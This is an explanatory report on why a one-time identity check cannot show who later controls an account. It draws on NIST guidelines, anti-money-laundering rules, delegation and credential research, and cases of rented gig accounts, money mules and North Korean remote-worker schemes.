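# Why one-time identity verification cannot establish who controls an account

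## What an identity check establishes and what it leaves open

Banks, employers, government agencies and online platforms use identity verification to find out who is opening an account. Specialists call this identity proofing, which means checking that a claimed identity is real and belongs to the person claiming it. Typically, the applicant shows a passport or driver's license. The service confirms that the document is genuine, compares the applicant's face with the photograph to confirm that the document is theirs, and then opens an account in that name. This check often happens once, at sign-up.

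The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes guidelines for such checks, which federal agencies follow and private firms may adopt. The current edition, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4, July 2025), includes accountability for high-risk actions (such as changing the rate at which a dam releases water) among its reasons for checking identities. A check at sign-up only partly meets that need, because it connects a name with an account on one day. Connecting that name with something the account did eight months later takes several more steps, any of which can fail even if the others succeed.

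### The links from a person to an action

The chain links a person to an identity document, the document to an account record, and the record to an authenticator (the password, key, device or biometric used to log in). It then links the authenticator to a logged-in session, the session to a particular action, and the action to whoever decided on it.

When a woman opens a bank account online with her passport, the bank needs to check that the passport is hers. NIST divides this process, called identity proofing, into three steps. In resolution, the bank collects enough information to distinguish her from everyone else it serves. In validation, it checks that the passport is authentic and her details are accurate, using the issuer's records or another reliable source. In verification, it confirms that she is the person to whom the issuer gave the passport.

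Enrollment then links the document to an account record. The service creates the record with a unique identifier and attaches the checked details to it. NIST's guidelines require the record to include the type and issuer of the evidence, the methods used to check it, the applicant's consents to the use of personal data, and every authenticator now attached to the account. They do not require it to include who uses the account afterwards, or on whose instructions.

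Attaching an authenticator, such as a phone, to an account record establishes that the phone opens the account, but does not ensure that only one person uses the phone. Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in the authentication volume of the *Digital Identity Guidelines* that people often have to share devices, such as a family phone that receives one-time codes, and advise that services should not refuse a device because several people have registered it.

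Authentication at login checks that the authenticator belongs to the account and that whoever is starting the session can use it. NIST's *Glossary* defines authentication as proving "possession and control" of an authenticator in order to demonstrate that one is the subscriber, NIST's word for the account holder. Possession and control means the ability to activate and use the authenticator. The service tests that ability and infers that the person who has it is the account holder. This inference is sound as long as account holders keep their authenticators to themselves.

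A successful login opens a session between the service and a piece of software, such as a browser or a phone app. The service issues the software a secret, often in a cookie, and treats later requests that carry the secret as part of the same session. Anyone who sits down at the unlocked computer can therefore continue the session. At the lowest of its three levels of authentication, NIST recommends a limit of 30 days before a fresh login. Some applications also hold an access token, a credential that lets them act for the account holder and that can remain valid long after the holder has left. Temoshok and colleagues therefore forbid services to treat a token on its own as a sign that the holder is present.

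Neither identity proofing nor authentication tests the remaining link, between an action and the person who decided on it. The closest thing in the guidelines is what NIST calls authentication intent, which requires the user to do something deliberate, such as press a button, before the login goes through. This defends against malware logging in without the user's knowledge. It confirms that the person pressing the button intends to log in, but not why they want to or who asked them to.

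### Account holder, operator and controller

This report distinguishes three roles. The account holder is the person whose identity the service verified and in whose name the account is held. The operator is the person or program that enters commands at a given moment. The controller is whoever decides what the account does, whether or not they enter the commands. Usually one person fills all three roles, which is why people normally just say "the user."

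Suppose the woman with the passport is retired and has a son who runs a small building firm. She has given him her old phone and the PIN, and he has been putting the firm's money through her account. He tells his office clerk to pay a timber merchant $4,000, and the clerk logs in on the phone and sends the money. The mother is the account holder, the clerk is the operator and the son is the controller.

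The bank's records of this payment accurately show the mother's account, a registered phone, the right PIN, the payee, the amount and the time, but they don't mention the clerk or the son. If an investigator later asks who made the payment, the bank can give the mother's name, but that only establishes whose account it is.

Small changes to the story can shift the roles while leaving the records nearly the same. If the son visits his mother and she types in the payment while he reads out the details, she is the operator as well as the holder, and he is still the controller. If he sets up a program to pay suppliers every Friday, the program is the operator. If the mother chooses her own payments and the clerk types them in for her, she is the controller again. That last arrangement is a form of delegation, which means giving another person or program authority to act on one's behalf. Lending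 an account means letting someone else direct it without the service's knowledge, and it is called sharing when it is free and renting when it is paid for. The son's use of the account is sharing, even if his timber purchases are innocent.

The holder's presence, consent and direction are also distinct. Presence means that she was there, consent that she agreed to the action, and direction that she decided on it. She was not there for the Tuesday payment and did not decide on it. It is debatable whether a general "use my account if you need to," said months earlier, counts as consent. When she types while her son dictates, she is present and agrees, but the decision is his. A face scan at that moment would succeed, but it would be evidence only of her presence.

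### NIST's assurance levels

NIST grades proofing and authentication on separate scales of three, so that a service can choose a level for each according to the harm a failure would do. (Another scale covers the passing of login results between organizations.)

Identity proofing at level 1 requires evidence of identity and a check of the applicant's basic details against reliable sources. Level 2 requires more evidence and stricter tests of it. Level 3 adds a supervised on-site session in which a trained agent deals directly with the applicant and collects a biometric sample, such as a fingerprint.

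Authentication level 1 requires only one factor, such as a password. Level 2 requires two different kinds, such as a password and a device. Level 3 also requires two, and one must use a cryptographic key that cannot leave the hardware that stores it. The levels give "basic," "high" and "very high" confidence, respectively, that the person logging in controls an authenticator attached to the account.

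At every level, the confidence concerns the authenticator. In the introduction to the authentication volume, Temoshok and colleagues make account holders responsible for keeping their secrets to themselves. They write that the levels are meant to protect against credential theft and "are not intended to protect against willful disclosure" by a subscriber. In most cases, they add, very few technical controls can detect and prevent such sharing. In their chapter on threats, they write that subscribers sometimes collude with attackers and that "virtually nothing can be done from an authentication perspective" to prevent it.

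A higher level does not help much. A key that cannot leave its device stops a thief from copying it, but the holder can still hand over the device and its PIN. A device that opens only with the holder's fingerprint is harder to lend because the holder must be present, but a willing holder can still unlock it for someone else.

The phrase "from an authentication perspective" leaves room for other kinds of remedies, and NIST lets each service choose among them. In the overview volume of the *Digital Identity Guidelines*, Temoshok, Proud-Madruga and colleagues (2025) tell agencies to assess the threats in their own setting. They observe that some benefits programs may be more exposed to "familial threats or collusion," and they allow agencies to add their own controls in response. They also list some subjects the guidelines do not explicitly address, including access to programming interfaces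 on a person's behalf, which is one way software comes to operate an account for someone else.

### Stolen identities and lent ones

The term "identity fraud" tends to cover two different ways an account can end up controlled by someone other than its named holder. In the first, someone opens the account with a stolen passport, a forged license or an invented identity. The check failed to catch the false identity, and a better check might have caught it. In the second, the holder opens the account honestly, in her own name, and lets someone else direct it. The check correctly confirmed her identity, but it could not have identified the person who controls the account.

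NIST's identity-proofing volume deals with failures of the check itself. Its table of threats includes forged evidence, synthetic identities, stolen documents, deepfake video and bots that enroll in bulk, but not a person who verifies an account in their own name and then lends it to someone else. The listed countermeasures would not stop that person, because their document is genuine according to the issuer's records and their face matches it. The service also sends notice of the new account to a confirmed address, which can alert a victim of identity theft, but a lender already expects the letter. Stricter proofing makes the recorded name more certain but does not show who controls the account. It may even make verified accounts more attractive to borrow, because it makes opening one under a false identity harder.

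A person can also fall between the two cases. In one of NIST's examples, someone submits identity documents to an attacker posing as a prospective employer. If the attacker talks that person through the whole sign-up, the check succeeds, as it does with a willing lender, but the person is a victim. For on-site sessions at the highest proofing level, NIST requires agents to be trained to recognize signs of manipulation and coercion. That could help a deceived applicant, but a willing applicant shows no such signs.

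The two failures also differ in how they are discovered and investigated. Someone whose identity was stolen has every reason to complain, which alerts the service, while someone who lends out their account has every reason to keep quiet. But the lender probably knows who has the phone, whereas the victim of identity theft knows nothing that would help an investigator. A correct name can therefore be useful even when the person named does not control the account.

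### The named customer and the person behind the account

Anti-money-laundering law has long recognized that the customer and the person in control may be different people. The international standard is a set of recommendations from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF, 2012), last amended in June 2026. The American version shows how this distinction works in practice and how far it extends.

*Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016), from the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), sets out four elements of customer due diligence. First, the bank must identify the customer and verify the identity. Second, it must identify the beneficial owners, meaning the people who own or control the customer. Third, it must understand the purpose of the relationship well enough to assess the risk. Fourth, it must keep monitoring so that it can report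 suspicious transactions and, where the risk calls for it, update its information. An ordinary identity check covers the first element.

When the customer is a company, FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) define the beneficial owners as each individual who owns 25 percent or more of it, directly or indirectly, plus one individual with significant responsibility for running it. Indirect stakes are added together, so in FinCEN's example, a woman who holds 20 percent through one company and 16⅔ percent through another has 36⅔ percent, and the bank needs her name. The company may not name "nominees" or "straw men" in place of the real owners.

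This is an improvement on taking the account name at face value, but much of it depends on what the customer says. The bank gets the names from whoever opens the account and may rely on them unless it knows of facts that cast reasonable doubt on them. It does not have to investigate the ownership structure, and it can verify an absent owner's identity from a photocopy. Since February 2026, banks have also no longer had to identify the owners again each time a company opens another account. They can limit the check to the company's first account, cases where they learn of facts that call the earlier information into question, and cases where it is needed under their own risk procedures. Control here means running the company, so the person the company names is a senior official, who may have nothing to do with a given payment.

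US regulations have included a definition much closer to "controller" since at least 2011. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Special Due Diligence for Correspondent Accounts and Private Banking Accounts* (2011) defines an account's beneficial owner as an individual whose control over the funds, or entitlement to them, in practice enables that individual to "control, manage or direct the account." Entitlement without that authority is not enough, so a child whose money an adult manages does not count. As the title indicates, though, the definition is for private banking and the accounts that banks hold for foreign banks.

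The retired mother's account falls under neither provision. The duty to identify beneficial owners in eCFR's *§ 1010.230 Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers* covers companies and similar bodies, and she is an individual with an ordinary account. Softer guidance applies to her. FinCEN's *Guidance on Obtaining and Retaining Beneficial Ownership Information* (2010), which the main US bank regulators issued jointly, warns that "nominal account holders" can conceal the true owner of criminal money. It suggests that a bank's procedures may include finding out whether a customer is acting for someone else, and for whom, though the customer can answer falsely.

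Under the same guidance, banks are expected to compare an account's actual activity with the activity they predicted. This is the part of due diligence that can detect a change of control after the account is opened. If a pensioner's account begins paying timber merchants, the payments do not fit her profile. The mismatch would give the bank a reason to ask her who is using the account, and perhaps to file a report, but it would not identify her son as the user.

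## Why an earlier check cannot show who is in control now

A bank that wants to know whether the retired mother still controls her account can look up the check she passed when she opened it, or check her again today. The old record is almost useless for this. A new check is also less useful than it seems, because she can pass it and then hand the phone back to her son.

### What the old record is worth as evidence

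Evidence helps to choose between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the other. Statisticians measure this with a likelihood ratio. Here, that is the probability of seeing the evidence if the holder has lent the account, divided by the probability of seeing it if she still directs it herself. Bayes' rule then gives the new odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

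Suppose a bank has 1,000 accounts and the holders of 20 have lent them to someone else. (The figures in this example and the ones that follow are hypothetical.) The odds that a randomly chosen account has been lent are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The account's file shows a genuine passport and a matching face. All 20 lent accounts have a record like that, and so do the other 980, because the bank requires one to open an account. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so the odds are still 1 to 49.

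The same record is strong evidence about whether the holder's identity is false. Suppose 1 applicant in 50 is an impostor, and the check passes 2 percent of impostors and 98 percent of honest applicants. The likelihood ratio is 1/49, so a pass cuts the odds of a false identity from 1:49 to 1:2,401. A better check that passes only 0.2 percent of impostors cuts the odds to about 1:24,000. The odds of lending stay at 1:49 with either check.

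Events after a handover can change the estimated probability that an account has been lent. If payments that don't fit the holder's profile appear on 30 percent of lent accounts and 1 percent of the rest, the likelihood ratio is 30. Seeing such payments would then raise the odds of lending from 1 to 49 (2 percent) to 30 to 49 (about 38 percent).

The age of the record also matters, but only because an older account has had more time to change hands. If half a percent of holders lent out their accounts each month and never took them back, other people would control about 4 percent of the accounts after eight months and 16 percent after three years, however strict the original check was. If the check was done this morning, there has been little time for a handover, but the holder may have opened the account in order to lend it.

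### Deterrence and a name to pursue

The ratio is exactly 1 only if every account went through the check. On a platform where verification is optional, it can be higher or lower. Suppose half of the accounts run by their own holders are verified. If people who plan to lend their accounts avoid giving their names, perhaps only 40 percent of lent accounts are verified, and the ratio is 0.8. If borrowers prefer verified accounts, the share might be 70 percent and the ratio 1.4, which would make a verified account slightly more suspect than an unverified one. Only a count of actual cases could show which effect is larger on a given platform, but both are small compared with the ratio of 30 for the odd payments.

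Where everyone must verify, any deterrent effect lowers the starting odds that an account is lent. If the check deters half of the people who would have lent out their accounts, the bank has about 10 lent accounts per 1,000 instead of 20. That helps the bank, but an account's verification record still doesn't help it tell whether that account is one of the 10.

An identity check can deter misuse because it gives the service someone to pursue. Lampson (2006), in *Practical Principles for Computer Security*, argues that security in the physical world depends more on punishment than on locks, and that computer security should too. A wrongdoer weighs the gain against the punishment multiplied by the chance of incurring it. Suppose an account holder could earn $500 by renting out an account and would lose $10,000 if caught. With a 2 percent chance of being caught, the expected loss is $200, so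 the rental is worthwhile. With a 10 percent chance, the expected loss is $1,000, so it is not. Without a verified name, the chance might be close to zero. The check therefore makes deterrence possible, but deterrence also depends on detection and enforcement.

The name also narrows an investigation. The likelihood ratio of 1 applies when comparing the holder with someone she lent the account to, but the record is very good evidence for the holder over a random stranger. If her identity is real and nobody stole her phone or tricked her out of her PIN, whoever directed the timber payment got access through her, perhaps with one or two other people in between.

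### Passing today's check for someone else

Repeating the check can also fail to show who is in control, because the account holder can pass it in person and then let someone else go on using the account. This is called relay. For example, when a bank's app requires a face scan, a son who uses his mother's account can drive to her house, have her look into the camera, and leave with the session open.

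Harder challenges don't solve this problem. Whatever the bank asks for, whether a fingerprint, a code or a turn of the head, a holder who runs her own account must be able to supply it. A holder who has lent her account has the same finger, phone and face, so if she is willing, she can respond as she would on her own behalf, and the bank receives the same data. A stricter test excludes more impostors, but it cannot exclude her without also excluding her when she is acting for herself.

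A new check measures whether the account holder is available and willing to be scanned. Suppose it passes 98 percent of holders who control their own accounts. If 90 percent of holders who have lent their accounts can and will show up for the scan, the likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.92, and a pass lowers the odds that an account has been lent only from 1:49 to 1:53. If the holders had instead rented their accounts to strangers and only 10 percent would show up, a pass would lower the odds to 1:480. The same check can therefore be useful for detecting anonymous rentals but nearly useless for detecting lending within families. For the same reason, results from repeated selfie checks on one service may not carry over to another.

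A failed check is only limited evidence that an account has been lent. With the 90 percent figure, 10 percent of lent accounts fail, compared with 2 percent of the others, so a lent account is five times as likely to fail. A failure raises the odds of lending to 5 to 49, a probability of about 9 percent, and most failures come from honest people in bad light.

Passing a challenge is good evidence that the mother was present. It may also be evidence that she agreed to the payment, if the screen described it and she read the description. If she was only asked to confirm her identity, passing doesn't show that she agreed to anything specific.

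An identity check is never evidence of who is directing an account. Even if a bank watched a mother through the camera for the whole session, her son could still be telling her what to do. Frequent checks would make the arrangement tiresome without changing who decides. The bank could ask her whether the decision was hers, but she could give any answer she liked. Who decided depends on what happened between mother and son before she used the phone, so the evidence is in their conversations and in where the money went.

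### What "speaks for" means

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) gives a formal account of how a machine traces a message to the person responsible for it. The account is designed for networks in which a request may pass through several computers before it reaches the file it concerns.

They call any source of requests a principal. People, machines and groups are principals, and so are channels, such as a keyboard connection or an encryption key. Only a channel can make a statement to a computer directly. A person always has to go through one, so the computer needs a rule for moving from the channel to the person. The rule uses a relation called "speaks for":

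If A speaks for B, and A says s, then B says s.

Formally, A speaks for B when A equals "A and B," a combined principal that says only what both say. Whenever A says something, the system therefore treats B as saying it too.

When the mother opened her account, the bank accepted that her phone speaks for her. On Tuesday the phone sent an instruction to pay $4,000 to a timber merchant, and the bank concluded that the mother said to pay it. This reasoning is valid even though the clerk pressed the buttons, because "says" here means only that others can proceed as though she had made the statement. Lampson and colleagues warn that the principal, in this case the mother, "may not be present and may never have seen" the statement.

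The bank believes that the phone speaks for the mother because she told the bank so. The theory's general rule, called the handoff axiom, is that if A says that B speaks for A, then B does speak for A. It follows that anyone who already speaks for A can authorize others to speak for A. Unless the bank adds its own conditions, whoever has the mother's phone can use it to register a second phone in her name, and instructions from the second phone then count as hers too.

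The paper uses relay to justify letting any principal A authorize another principal B to speak for it. Without that authority, B could ask A to make the statement, with the same effect, as long as A is "competent and accessible." If a bank refused to recognize any handoff, the son could still ask his mother to make the payment, and the bank would know even less about his part in it. The paper concedes in a footnote that the general axiom is too powerful and that it would be better to assume only some cases of it. For example, a handoff can cover a single file or only requests to read. Such limits restrict what B can do as a delegate, but B can still ask A to make the statement.

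The theory also cannot establish that a channel made a given statement. Lampson and colleagues state that they take such facts as assumptions, and they give informal reasons for trusting particular channels, mostly based on who could know a key. They write that a channel using a shared secret key speaks for the set of principals that know the key. By that standard, the mother's phone and PIN speak for a set of three people, although the bank's database lists only one person.

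The notation "A quoting B" discloses the person behind a statement by having A report that B said something. If the mother sent the payment as "mother quoting son," she would be telling the bank that he was involved. But she would have to choose to include him, and the bank would have only her word for it, since a principal that quotes another may be mistaken or lying.

*Two Facets of Authentication* (Abadi, 1998) distinguishes two uses of a login that people often confuse: assigning responsibility and giving credit. A file server assigns responsibility when it deletes a file because a user with the right to delete it takes responsibility for the request. A contest organizer gives credit when awarding a prize for factoring a large number, and needs to know whose answer it is. A design that is adequate for assigning responsibility can fail for giving credit. In one of Abadi's examples, a user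 signs a temporary key, and the server can then hold that user responsible for every message sent with it, even if the user has given the key to a delegate. In a contest, though, an attacker could sign someone else's temporary key and collect the prize.

Abadi fixes this by having the sender include their own name in messages signed with the temporary key. An attacker who lacks the secret half of that key cannot sign such messages. The fix ties the message to someone who had the key, but it does not show that they thought of the answer, since a contestant can always submit a friend's solution. The question of who decided on the timber payment is closer to credit than to responsibility, and bank logins serve mainly to assign responsibility. Abadi's example of taking responsibility for a delegate is letting a friend withdraw money from one's bank account.

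### When delegation can be confined

A computer system can prevent programs from handing off access to one another under a strict condition, set out in *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003). The paper defends capability systems, in which a program can use a resource only if it holds an unforgeable reference to it, called a capability. Critics had claimed that such systems could not stop one program from passing its access to another.

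In some capability systems, a message can travel only along a capability. To share a resource called Carol with a program called Bob, a program called Alice needs capabilities to both. The designer can prevent this sharing by never giving Alice access to Bob. No transfer can connect two programs that have no path between them, so the designer can check for confinement by looking for paths. KeyKOS, an operating system from the 1980s, confined programs in practice.

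Miller and colleagues contrast this with a model in which capabilities are like door keys that people can copy and give to anyone. They agree that confinement fails in that model. A password or PIN fits this model because the mother can tell it to anyone she can talk to.

Even with an authenticator nobody can copy, she could still take orders from someone else, so it would not move her into the better-behaved model. Miller and colleagues' reply to an older objection shows why. In 1984 the security researcher W. E. Boebert described an attack in which a low-clearance user writes a capability into shared memory, and a high-clearance user picks it up and uses it to leak secrets. Miller and colleagues answer that most capability systems keep capabilities separate from ordinary data, so users can exchange data without exchanging access. This defeats the attack, but the low-clearance user can still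 write data that the high-clearance user reads, and the design does not stop that data from being instructions.

The paper also describes forwarders, which pass along the messages they receive. Alice can give Bob a forwarder instead of her access to Carol, and Bob can use it as if it were Carol until Alice shuts it off. Miller and colleagues offer this as a way to make access revocable, but it also shows that Alice can act for Bob without giving up her key, as an account holder does in a relay.

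A service could confine control of an account in this way only by blocking every way someone could tell the holder what to do. Exam supervisors can do something like this for three hours in an examination hall, but a bank cannot do it to a customer at home. One short message from the son is enough to direct a payment.

Rules against delegation have the same problem. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an identity standards industry group, describes two easy ways around a ban. A user can share the secret or, if that is impossible, carry out requests for the other person. In both cases, the audit trail does not show who is responsible. The draft calls sharing a secret impersonation, because the service cannot tell the two people apart and cannot block one without blocking the other.

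Karp makes the same argument in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* and recommends asking people not to delegate, then recording the exceptions. Karp also edits the foundation's draft, so the two sources are not independent, and the evidence is years of consulting experience rather than measurement. Still, people can get around a ban because they can talk to each other, and no survey is needed to show that. It is less clear how many would do so, though Karp and the foundation both expect most people to respect a reasonable request.

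### Credentials that are costly to lend

Cryptographers have tried to deter lending where they could not prevent it. In 1996 Dwork, Lotspiech and Naor, in *Digital Signets*, proposed a "self-enforcing" scheme to discourage paying customers from passing on films, music and software. A customer who wants to help others get the content must either reveal something sensitive, such as a credit card number, or run an underground channel with about as much capacity as the legitimate one.

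The underground channel is a relay, and the scheme makes it hard to run by forcing it to carry a large amount of data. Sending a film to thousands of people took substantial equipment in 1996. But an instruction to pay a timber merchant fits in a text message, so the same defense gives an account almost no protection.

Later designs tied a valuable secret to a credential, a digital proof of some fact such as membership or age. In *Self-Delegation with Controlled Propagation*, Goldreich, Pfitzmann and Rivest wanted to let users pass access rights to a temporary key on their own laptop, while making it unsafe to pass them to other people. In the system that Lysyanskaya, Rivest, Sahai and Wolf described in 1999, a user can share a credential only by sharing a master secret key. A certification authority is supposed to admit only people with a stake in keeping that key secret. Lysyanskaya and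 her colleagues note that an authority that cheats can admit users "who have nothing to lose in the outside world," and the risk of exposing the key does not deter them from sharing.

*An Efficient System for Non-transferable Anonymous Credentials with Optional Anonymity Revocation* (Camenisch and Lysyanskaya, 2001) compares two versions of this deterrent. In the PKI-assured version, sharing a credential also exposes a valuable key from outside the system, such as the key to the user's bank account. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya point out that not everyone has such a key. In their alternative, all-or-nothing sharing, giving away one credential gives away all of them.

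In all-or-nothing sharing, each user has a master secret. When a user registers with an organization, she encrypts the secrets for that registration so that only her master secret can decrypt them, and proves, without revealing them, that she did so correctly. The organization publishes the encrypted secrets along with the related credential data. They are useless to others as long as she keeps her master secret to herself. If she gives it to a friend, he can look up every organization's public records, decrypt her secrets and use all her credentials.

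This required new cryptography because the scheme encrypts a user's secret keys under her own public keys, a case the usual definitions of secure encryption don't cover. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya built an encryption method that does, and proved it secure in an idealized model that treats a hash function as perfectly random. With the 1,024-bit keys of the time, registering took about 200 exponentiations, which are slow operations, compared with about 22 for showing a credential in their basic system.

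They also designed a credential that punishes a second use. To show it, the user answers a random challenge c with the number r = cx + s, where x is her master secret and s is another secret tied to the credential. One answer hides x. If she and a friend both use the credential, they produce two answers, r₁ and r₂, to two challenges, c₁ and c₂, and simple subtraction gives

x = (r₁ − r₂) / (c₁ − c₂)

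Whoever sees both answers then has her master secret.

These designs make it riskier to hand over a credential. To rent one to a stranger, the holder must trust the stranger with everything else she has in the system. The risk is much lower within a family, where a mother may already trust her son that far.

All-or-nothing credential systems do little to prevent relay. The penalty applies if the user gives away her master secret, but she can lend a credential without doing so. Laurie raised this objection to a related design in *Unforgeable Blinded Credentials*, on a cryptography mailing list in 2006. A friend who borrows the credential can pass each request for proof back to her, and she can answer it while keeping the secret. The privacy of these systems makes this safer for her, because the proof reveals nothing about the secret to the service that checks it or to the friend who relays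 it.

Replying in *Unforgeable Blinded Credentials*, Finney (2006) agreed and added that the embedded secrets do little to deter sharing anyway. Card numbers and US Social Security numbers already circulate among criminals, and someone who got a credential with a stolen number would not mind exposing it. Finney thought blacklisting was the only good solution. However, a service can blacklist a shared credential only after it discovers the sharing, and a relayed proof looks the same as any other.

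Relay requires the holder or her device to be available to answer each time. Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues (2006), in *How to Win the Clone Wars*, added a limit on volume. Their credential can be shown at most n times in a given period, such as ten times a day, and then refreshes. Lending it uses up the holder's own allowance, which would hamper anyone trying to serve a hundred customers with one credential but would not affect a son who makes two payments a week. Puddu, Lain and colleagues (2019), in *TEEvil*, built a working prototype of software for leasing accounts, designed so that services could not distinguish the renter's actions from the holder's ordinary use.

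## How accounts pass from the verified person to others, and how often

Repeating an identity check exposes an account that someone else is using only if the verified person can't or won't come back to pass the check again. That depends on how the account changed hands. A son who uses his mother's bank login can call her and ask her to repeat the check, but a stranger who bought a courier account may be unable to find the seller. A service can judge its exposure by asking which of the arrangements below its customers have a reason to use.

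| Arrangement | What the holder usually knows | Can the holder pass a later check? | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing at home | Who has the login and roughly what they do with it | Almost always | The relative, and often the holder, who gets help |
| Sharing at work | That colleagues use the login, but seldom who did what | Yes, until the holder leaves the job | The employer and colleagues, who save time or fees |
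| Renting | That someone pays to use the account, though perhaps not who | Usually, because the rent stops if the account closes | The holder, the renter and sometimes a broker |
| Outright sale | Very little after the sale | Rarely, unless the buyer pays for more help | The seller once, the buyer for as long as the account lasts |
| Lending a bank account to a launderer | Anything from the whole scheme to a false story about a job | Often, but the money may already be gone | The launderer, and the holder if there is a fee |
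| Acting under instruction | What to type, say or sign, and sometimes why | Always, because the holder is the operator | Whoever gives the instructions, and the holder if there is pay |

People move between these rows. For example, a cousin who borrows a courier account for a week may start paying for it, and someone who has sold an account may agree to do another face scan for an extra fee.

### Sharing, renting and selling

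People usually start sharing an account for convenience. A couple pays bills from one login, or an office keeps a single login for a supplier's website because the supplier charges for each user. At home, the verified person generally knows who is using the account. At work, the verified person may be whichever employee signed up, and she may not learn what a colleague ordered in her name until the invoice arrives. The login may also keep working after she leaves the company, when she can no longer see how it is used. Neither couples nor offices have much reason to tell the service that they share a login.

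People openly advertise accounts for rent, at least driver accounts. Rideshare and delivery apps check a driver's license and background before they open an account, so an account that has already passed is worth money to someone who would fail. *For Sale on Facebook*, published in April 2025 by the US watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, reproduces many of the advertisements. One seller asked $115 for 30 days' use of a DoorDash, Uber Eats or Uber driver account. Buying the same accounts outright cost $430, $385 and $350 respectively.

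Those sale prices equal only three to four months' rent, although an account could in principle earn rent for years. They are most likely this low because a buyer can't count on keeping the account past the next time the app asks for the holder's face. A holder who is still collecting rent has a reason to show up for that check. Some sellers partly make up for their absence by offering documents, as in another advertisement that promised accounts "with legal documents available."

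The person named on a rented account may not have agreed to its use. In 2021 the US Justice Department charged 19 Brazilian nationals with opening driver accounts under stolen identities and renting or selling them. CBS News spoke to people in Los Angeles County who learned of such accounts in their names only when tax forms arrived. One couple's form reported nearly $7,000 in Uber earnings over two months, though neither had ever driven for the company. A renter who deals with a broker cannot easily tell whether the person named on the account was paid to lend it or, like that couple, never agreed to its use.

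People often rent an account to get a job they could not get otherwise. *Migration and Migrant Labour in the Gig Economy* (van Doorn, Ferrari and Graham, 2022) describes the subleasing of courier accounts as typically exploitative, but also as "a lifeline to many workers" who lack the papers to register themselves. The paper draws on two research projects with gig workers in Amsterdam, Bangalore, Berlin, Cape Town, Johannesburg and New York, in which researchers held hundreds of in-depth interviews, followed workers through their routines and ran workshops. Until shortly before the paper was written, delivery companies had made little effort to check who was using their accounts. Some people rent out accounts on a larger scale. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, describes a woman who made thousands of dollars by fraudulently renting out Uber and DoorDash accounts before Uber tipped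 off the FBI.

An unfamiliar courier may be an authorized substitute rather than someone renting the account. Deliveroo, a British delivery company, bans account renting but lets couriers send substitutes whose identity the company has checked, as Duffy reports in *'Incredibly concerning'*. A customer at the door can't tell an authorized substitute from a renter, but Deliveroo can if the courier registered the substitute.

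### Money mules and holders who follow instructions

A money mule is someone who lets criminal money pass through their bank account. *Following the Fraud*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, describes scam victims whose payments go to an account that a mule operates but the fraudster controls. In this crime, then, the operator and the controller are routinely different people. RUSI also found that the money sometimes stays in a mule's account for no more than 15 minutes. Nearly all mules could pass an identity check the following month, but by then the check would not recover any of the money.

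Mules vary more than other lenders in what they know. Some knowingly sell the use of their account, while others answer a job advertisement. *Fraudscape 2026* (2026), from Cifas, a UK fraud-prevention body whose members report cases to a shared database, lists job scams, "business opportunities" and overpayments to people selling on online marketplaces among the lures. A seller who receives $900 for a $400 bicycle and sends $500 to an account the buyer names may believe she is correcting a mistake.

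An account holder who types a payment herself on someone else's instructions has not lent her account. Acting under instruction is the hardest of these arrangements to detect by checking who is logged in, because the account holder is the one logged in.

Remote employment has several paid versions of this role. *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), hosted by the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), compiles several governments' information about North Koreans who take remote technology jobs under other people's names to earn money for their government. The workers hire proxies to create accounts and attend interviews. They also ask third parties to receive their pay, keep a share and forward the rest abroad. The governments urge platforms to require in-person interviews, but they also report that proxies now meet employers in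 person to win their trust.

An FBI announcement of October 2026, quoted in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026), lists further services that Americans perform for a fee: appearing on camera, taking part in meetings, completing urine tests and submitting fingerprints. According to the FBI, the recruiters discuss where to find Americans "facing financial stress" and usually pose as Chinese or other East Asian nationals who need a temporary presence in the United States, or as Eastern Europeans displaced by war. A person who hosts a laptop for such a client may know that the client is hiding something without knowing what.

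### Two cases of real identities on loan

Between 2021 and 2024, at least 13 US companies paid Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong, of Bowie, Maryland, more than $970,000 to develop software, although he had no college degree or software development experience. The Justice Department's *Maryland Man Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Wire Fraud* describes one of these jobs in detail.

On January 30, 2023, a man in Shenyang, China, whom prosecutors call John Doe, applied in Vong's name for a job at a Virginia technology company. The job required US citizenship. The résumé falsely listed a bachelor's degree and 16 years of experience. On March 28, Vong himself attended an online interview with the company's chief executive and showed his own genuine Maryland driver's license and US passport, and the company hired him.

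It then assigned him to a contract for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), working on software that several government agencies used to manage sensitive information about national defense. The FAA authorized him to receive a Personal Identity Verification card, which gives access to federal buildings and computer systems. Vong installed remote-access software on a laptop the company sent him, and from March to July, Doe did the work from China using Vong's credentials. The company paid Vong more than $28,000 for this job, and he sent part of it overseas.

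Every identity check in this case was correct. The man on the screen was Minh Vong, and he was a US citizen, as the company had wanted to confirm. Vong was the account holder and Doe was the operator. Doe probably also decided how to do the work, but prosecutors believe he was a North Korean raising revenue for his government, so someone above him may have been choosing the jobs. Vong knew more than many account lenders do, including that someone else was doing the work and that Doe lived next to North Korea. He was also available throughout, so he would have passed a second passport check in May as easily as he passed the one in March.

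A technical interview might have gone worse for the man the chief executive spoke to, because he could not write software. But it would have tested his competence rather than his identity, which was genuine. In December 2025 a federal court sentenced him to 15 months in prison.

The hiring checks in the Georgia cases were more intrusive. Alexander Paul Travis was an active-duty soldier at Fort Gordon, near Augusta. Jason Salazar and Audricus Phagnasay lived in California. According to the Justice Department's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme* (March 2026), all three let remote workers overseas use their names from about September 2019 to November 2022.

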